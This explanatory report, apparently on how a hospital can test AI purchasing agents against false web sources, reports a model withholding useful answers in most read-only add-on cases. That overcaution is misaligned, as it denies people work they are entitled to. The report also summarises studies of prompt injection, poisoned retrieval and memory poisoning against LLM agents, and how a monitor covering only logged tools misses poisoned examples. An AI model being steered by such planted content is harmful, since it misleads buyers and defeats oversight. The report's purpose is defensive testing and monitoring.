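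The final set contains 300 cases, 60 each for advertising, bias, harmful output, hidden instructions and misinformation. Dong and colleagues ran each case three times on each of 17 models, which are now more than a year old. GPT-4.1-mini produced the harmful outcome in 90.5% of runs when the software searched once on its behalf, 77.8% when it could call the search tool itself, and 57.4% in a deep-research design. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calling the search tool itself, did so in 4.6% of runs. Misinformation cases produced the harmful outcome most often.

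Much of the deep-research design's apparent safety advantage over simple tool calling came from how many searches each agent made, according to the later version of the study. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's failure rates when both designs were allowed the same number of searches.

| Design | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, model decides when to stop | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
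| Tool calling, must use the full allowance | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, model decides when to stop | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use the full allowance | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

A larger allowance made no difference to the tool-calling agent until the researchers forced it to keep searching. However, the false website appeared only in the first search, so all later results were authentic. A real attacker's pages could appear in later searches too, so the hospital's engineers should also put false material there.

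Dong and colleagues also tried two defences. A reminder that websites may be unreliable had little effect. A filter that used GPT-4.1-mini to remove unreliable pages cut failures by about half, although it caught only 44.2% of the false websites. Most of those it caught were barely disguised, so the filter would probably do worse against a careful fraudster. GPT-4.1-mini could often identify a bad source when that was its only task, yet relied on such sources when answering questions, which is a reason to check sources in a separate step.

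The researchers warn that their figures measure how susceptible agents are in a simulation, not how often deployed agents fail. They also found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked pages in ordinary search results, or 4.3%, came from content farms or similar low-credibility sites.

### AgentFence, a test of the software around the model

In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, in eight agent frameworks. They gave it 91 research questions and applied 14 kinds of attack gradually over long conversations. They counted a "security break" only if the log showed that the agent had crossed a boundary, for example by using a tool without permission, or that hostile material had caused a wrong answer.

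The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Poisoned retrieval caused breaks in 47% of runs on average. Frameworks did worse if they gave the agent more tools, allowed more retries or kept planning, memory and permissions less separate. In two of the agents, switching off permanent memory reduced breaks from poisoned retrieval and manipulated plans by up to 35%. Looser settings, such as larger budgets, changed the break rate for poisoned retrieval by less than ten percentage points.

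The main results come from one older model, although a smaller check with a second model gave the same relative differences between designs. Puppala and colleagues don't claim to rank the frameworks as products. Wrong answers caused by hostile material made up only 18% of the breaks, so the overall rates are weak evidence of which framework would best resist a false certificate. The hospital can still use the method by changing one component at a time, for example by running the same questions with and without the agent's memory.

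### What zero failures can show

Suppose an agent passes all *n* cases in a test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the reasoning behind it to AI safety tests and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised the rule in 1983. With no failures in 308 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

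The number 308 comes from SearchGEO, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product. But Chen, Ren and colleagues included 44 cases without an attack, so only 264 cases tested the model's resistance, and the limit rises to 1.1%. Those 264 cases apply six attacks to each of the same 44 questions. If the model responds to all six versions of a question in the same way, the test has only 44 independent cases and the limit is about 7%. Even that limit applies only to similar attacks, since the same model did much worse in FORGE.

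A clean result is also little evidence of safety if an unsafe agent would have passed. Suppose an unsafe agent fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails 10% of the time. Under Kaur's method, one pass multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by nine. If both kinds of agent fail equally often, a pass provides no evidence of safety.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) contains such a case. On a set of office tasks, every attack failed, even against an undefended agent, so the tasks couldn't show which defence was best. In the run the paper examines, the agent read the hidden instructions and ignored them because the user had asked only for a summary of appointments. When tasks required the agent to act, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 19% of the time in banking and 58% in a workplace chat service. The hospital's test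 cases should therefore end in an order or a payment rather than a summary.

An agent that never opens the false source hasn't been tested against it, so a low failure rate doesn't show that the agent is robust. This applies to Llama-3-70B's low rate in POTEMKIN's loops. Bi and colleagues therefore calculate failure rates only from runs in which the agent met the false evidence. The hospital should report the failure rate for those runs and for all runs. If the agent meets a false page in 60 of 120 runs and places a wrong order only in 15 of those 60, it fails in 25% of the runs with exposure and 12.5% of all runs. The first figure measures how the agent handles false evidence, while the second also depends on what its searches return.

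### Test the defence on honest suppliers and informed attackers

A test must also count what a defence wrongly rejects, since FORGE's two filters discarded most legitimate recommendations. The warning in Bi and colleagues' test was a milder defence, but it still made all ten models' answers less useful and increased the amount of text they processed by 24.5% on average.

Most of the suppliers a defence rejects can be honest, even if the defence seems accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new suppliers are fraudulent, and the defence catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 10% of the honest ones. It would stop 18 fraudulent suppliers and 98 honest ones. The engineers should therefore include plenty of small, honest suppliers in the test.

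Those cases should carry the same stakes as real orders. When Chen, Ren and colleagues changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the add-on only read data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped denying that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine. It still withheld a useful answer in 75% of cases.

The engineers also need to test against an attacker who knows the defence. Luo and Chen call their attack rates lower bounds because they didn't look for the most effective attack. If the hospital's rule requires a lead of more than two votes, a test with two hostile pages will make the rule look better than it is. A tester who knows the rule should choose the test conditions within the saved copy, and the engineers should set some cases aside until they have finished adjusting the defence.

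### Signs that an agent may be isolated

Once the agent is in use, nobody can compare its answers with a clean run. Buyers' satisfaction won't help much, because in SafeSearch an automated judge rated tool-calling agents' answers slightly more helpful with the false website present (92.2 out of 100) than without it (91.4). The hospital therefore needs signals that don't depend on how helpful an answer seems.

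| Signal | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to questions the hospital can already answer | Swapped results, outdated copies, broken tools | Lies about one supplier | Proposed for the agent |
| Different replies through a second network | A local hijack or a split view | A falsehood that every visitor sees | Established for certificates, proposed for the agent |
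| Differences from saved copies | Records that change or disappear | A record that was false from the start | Used by rank-tracking companies on search results |
| Sudden loss of disagreement | Results that one party controls | An attacker who leaves some disagreement | Proposed for the agent |
| Stale dates | Withheld updates | One missing notice among many | Used by Bitcoin nodes |
| Low credibility rating from a separate model | Answers with weak support | Convincing falsehoods | Tested on agents in SearchGEO |
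| Pages flagged by a filter | Crude false websites | More than half of the false websites tested | Tested on agents in SafeSearch |

For the first signal, buyers could confirm the status of ten suppliers by telephone, including one whose certificate the certifier has recently withdrawn. The agent would then look up the same suppliers every day with its usual tools. This test would quickly expose a general fault, such as Google's swapped result pages.

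As with trial checks of a new directory, a selective attacker can answer all ten questions honestly. The hospital can't use the fraudulent glove supplier as a known question because it doesn't yet know that the supplier is fraudulent. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) studies a similar strategy, in which an attacker first gives coding agents verifiable help and later exploits their trust. The software should at least mix the known questions with real ones and change them often, so an attacker can't recognise them.

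The hospital needs to know how much disagreement is normal before it can treat a loss of disagreement as a warning sign. Suppose 30% of its supplier searches usually return at least one page that contradicts the others. Ten searches in a row without a contradiction would then happen by chance 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Such a run would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove an attack.

All these signals depend on complete logs. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks in which the surrounding software gave the agent a poisoned example without a logged memory search. In 141 successful attacks, the agent never read the example through a logged tool, so a monitor covering only those tools would have missed them. The hospital's software should log everything it gives the model.

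### Bitcoin's check for an overdue block

Bitcoin nodes treat a long gap without new blocks as a sign of possible isolation. The network produces a block about every ten minutes, so a node that receives none for a long time may have lost contact with honest nodes. In the discussion *Syncing headers with feeler-peers*, Heilman quotes the software's rule that a node treats its latest block as possibly stale after 30 minutes without a new one, unless it is already downloading another. A developer's comment in *Clarify eviction protection scope of outbound block-relay-only peers* explains that the check exists in case the node is "partitioned off the honest network".

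In *Connect to a new outbound peer if our tip is stale*, sdaftuar (2017) proposed that the node respond by opening one extra connection, as an alternative to an earlier plan to drop a neighbour. If the node later has too many connections, it drops the neighbour that has gone longest without announcing a new block. A false alarm therefore does little harm, and if the alarm is real, the extra connection may reach an honest neighbour.

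False alarms are common because blocks arrive at random. The chance of waiting more than three times the average interval is e^−3, or about 5%, so at 144 blocks a day there will be about seven such gaps without any attack. *No feeler connection is made when our tip is stale* (muoitranduc, 2019) reports ten or more warnings a day on some nodes. Those nodes had also stopped making brief trial connections to new addresses, which muoitranduc suspected was a software fault. An alarm should not switch off another defence, such as these trial connections.

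The hospital could apply the same rule to the regulator's recall notices. Suppose the regulator publishes 250 notices a year, about one per working day, at random times. If the software raises an alarm after three working days without a notice, it will raise about 12 false alarms a year (250 × e^−3). If it waits six days, it will raise fewer than one a year. The shorter limit is practical if the first response to an alarm is just an extra lookup by another route.

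An attacker can defeat this check too by passing on every notice except the one about its own gloves. Numbering the notices consecutively would help, because the software could then detect that number 118 was missing between 117 and 119.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

The software should first stop any action the hospital can't undo. It would hold orders, payments and software installations, and stop saving new facts to the agent's memory. The agent could continue with drafts and comparisons. The software should also save the pages, logs and times before anyone restarts the agent, since a restart could destroy the evidence.

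Next, the software should repeat the lookup through a route that the engineers prepared in advance and that uses a different network, name-lookup service and search index. It should use the stored addresses for the certifier's and regulator's registers. It must not accept a replacement route that a web page or tool suggests during the incident.

If the second route gives the same current records, the software can release the order and log a false alarm. If the records differ or the second route doesn't respond, a buyer should call the certifier, using the number in the hospital's contract. The buyer needs to see both sets of records, not just the agent's summary. A member of staff, not the agent, should decide when normal ordering resumes. If a false record has reached the agent's memory, staff also need to remove everything based on it.

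The hospital has to plan for alarms. If four independent signals each give a false alarm on 1% of orders, an agent that places 50 orders a week will cause about two false alarms a week. Attackers could also trigger alarms on purpose, so the hospital should keep enough gloves in stock that an order can wait for a telephone check.

The engineers can rehearse the whole response in the test system by blocking the certifier's register while the agent is preparing an order. They would then check that the order stops, the second route works and a buyer receives the message in time.
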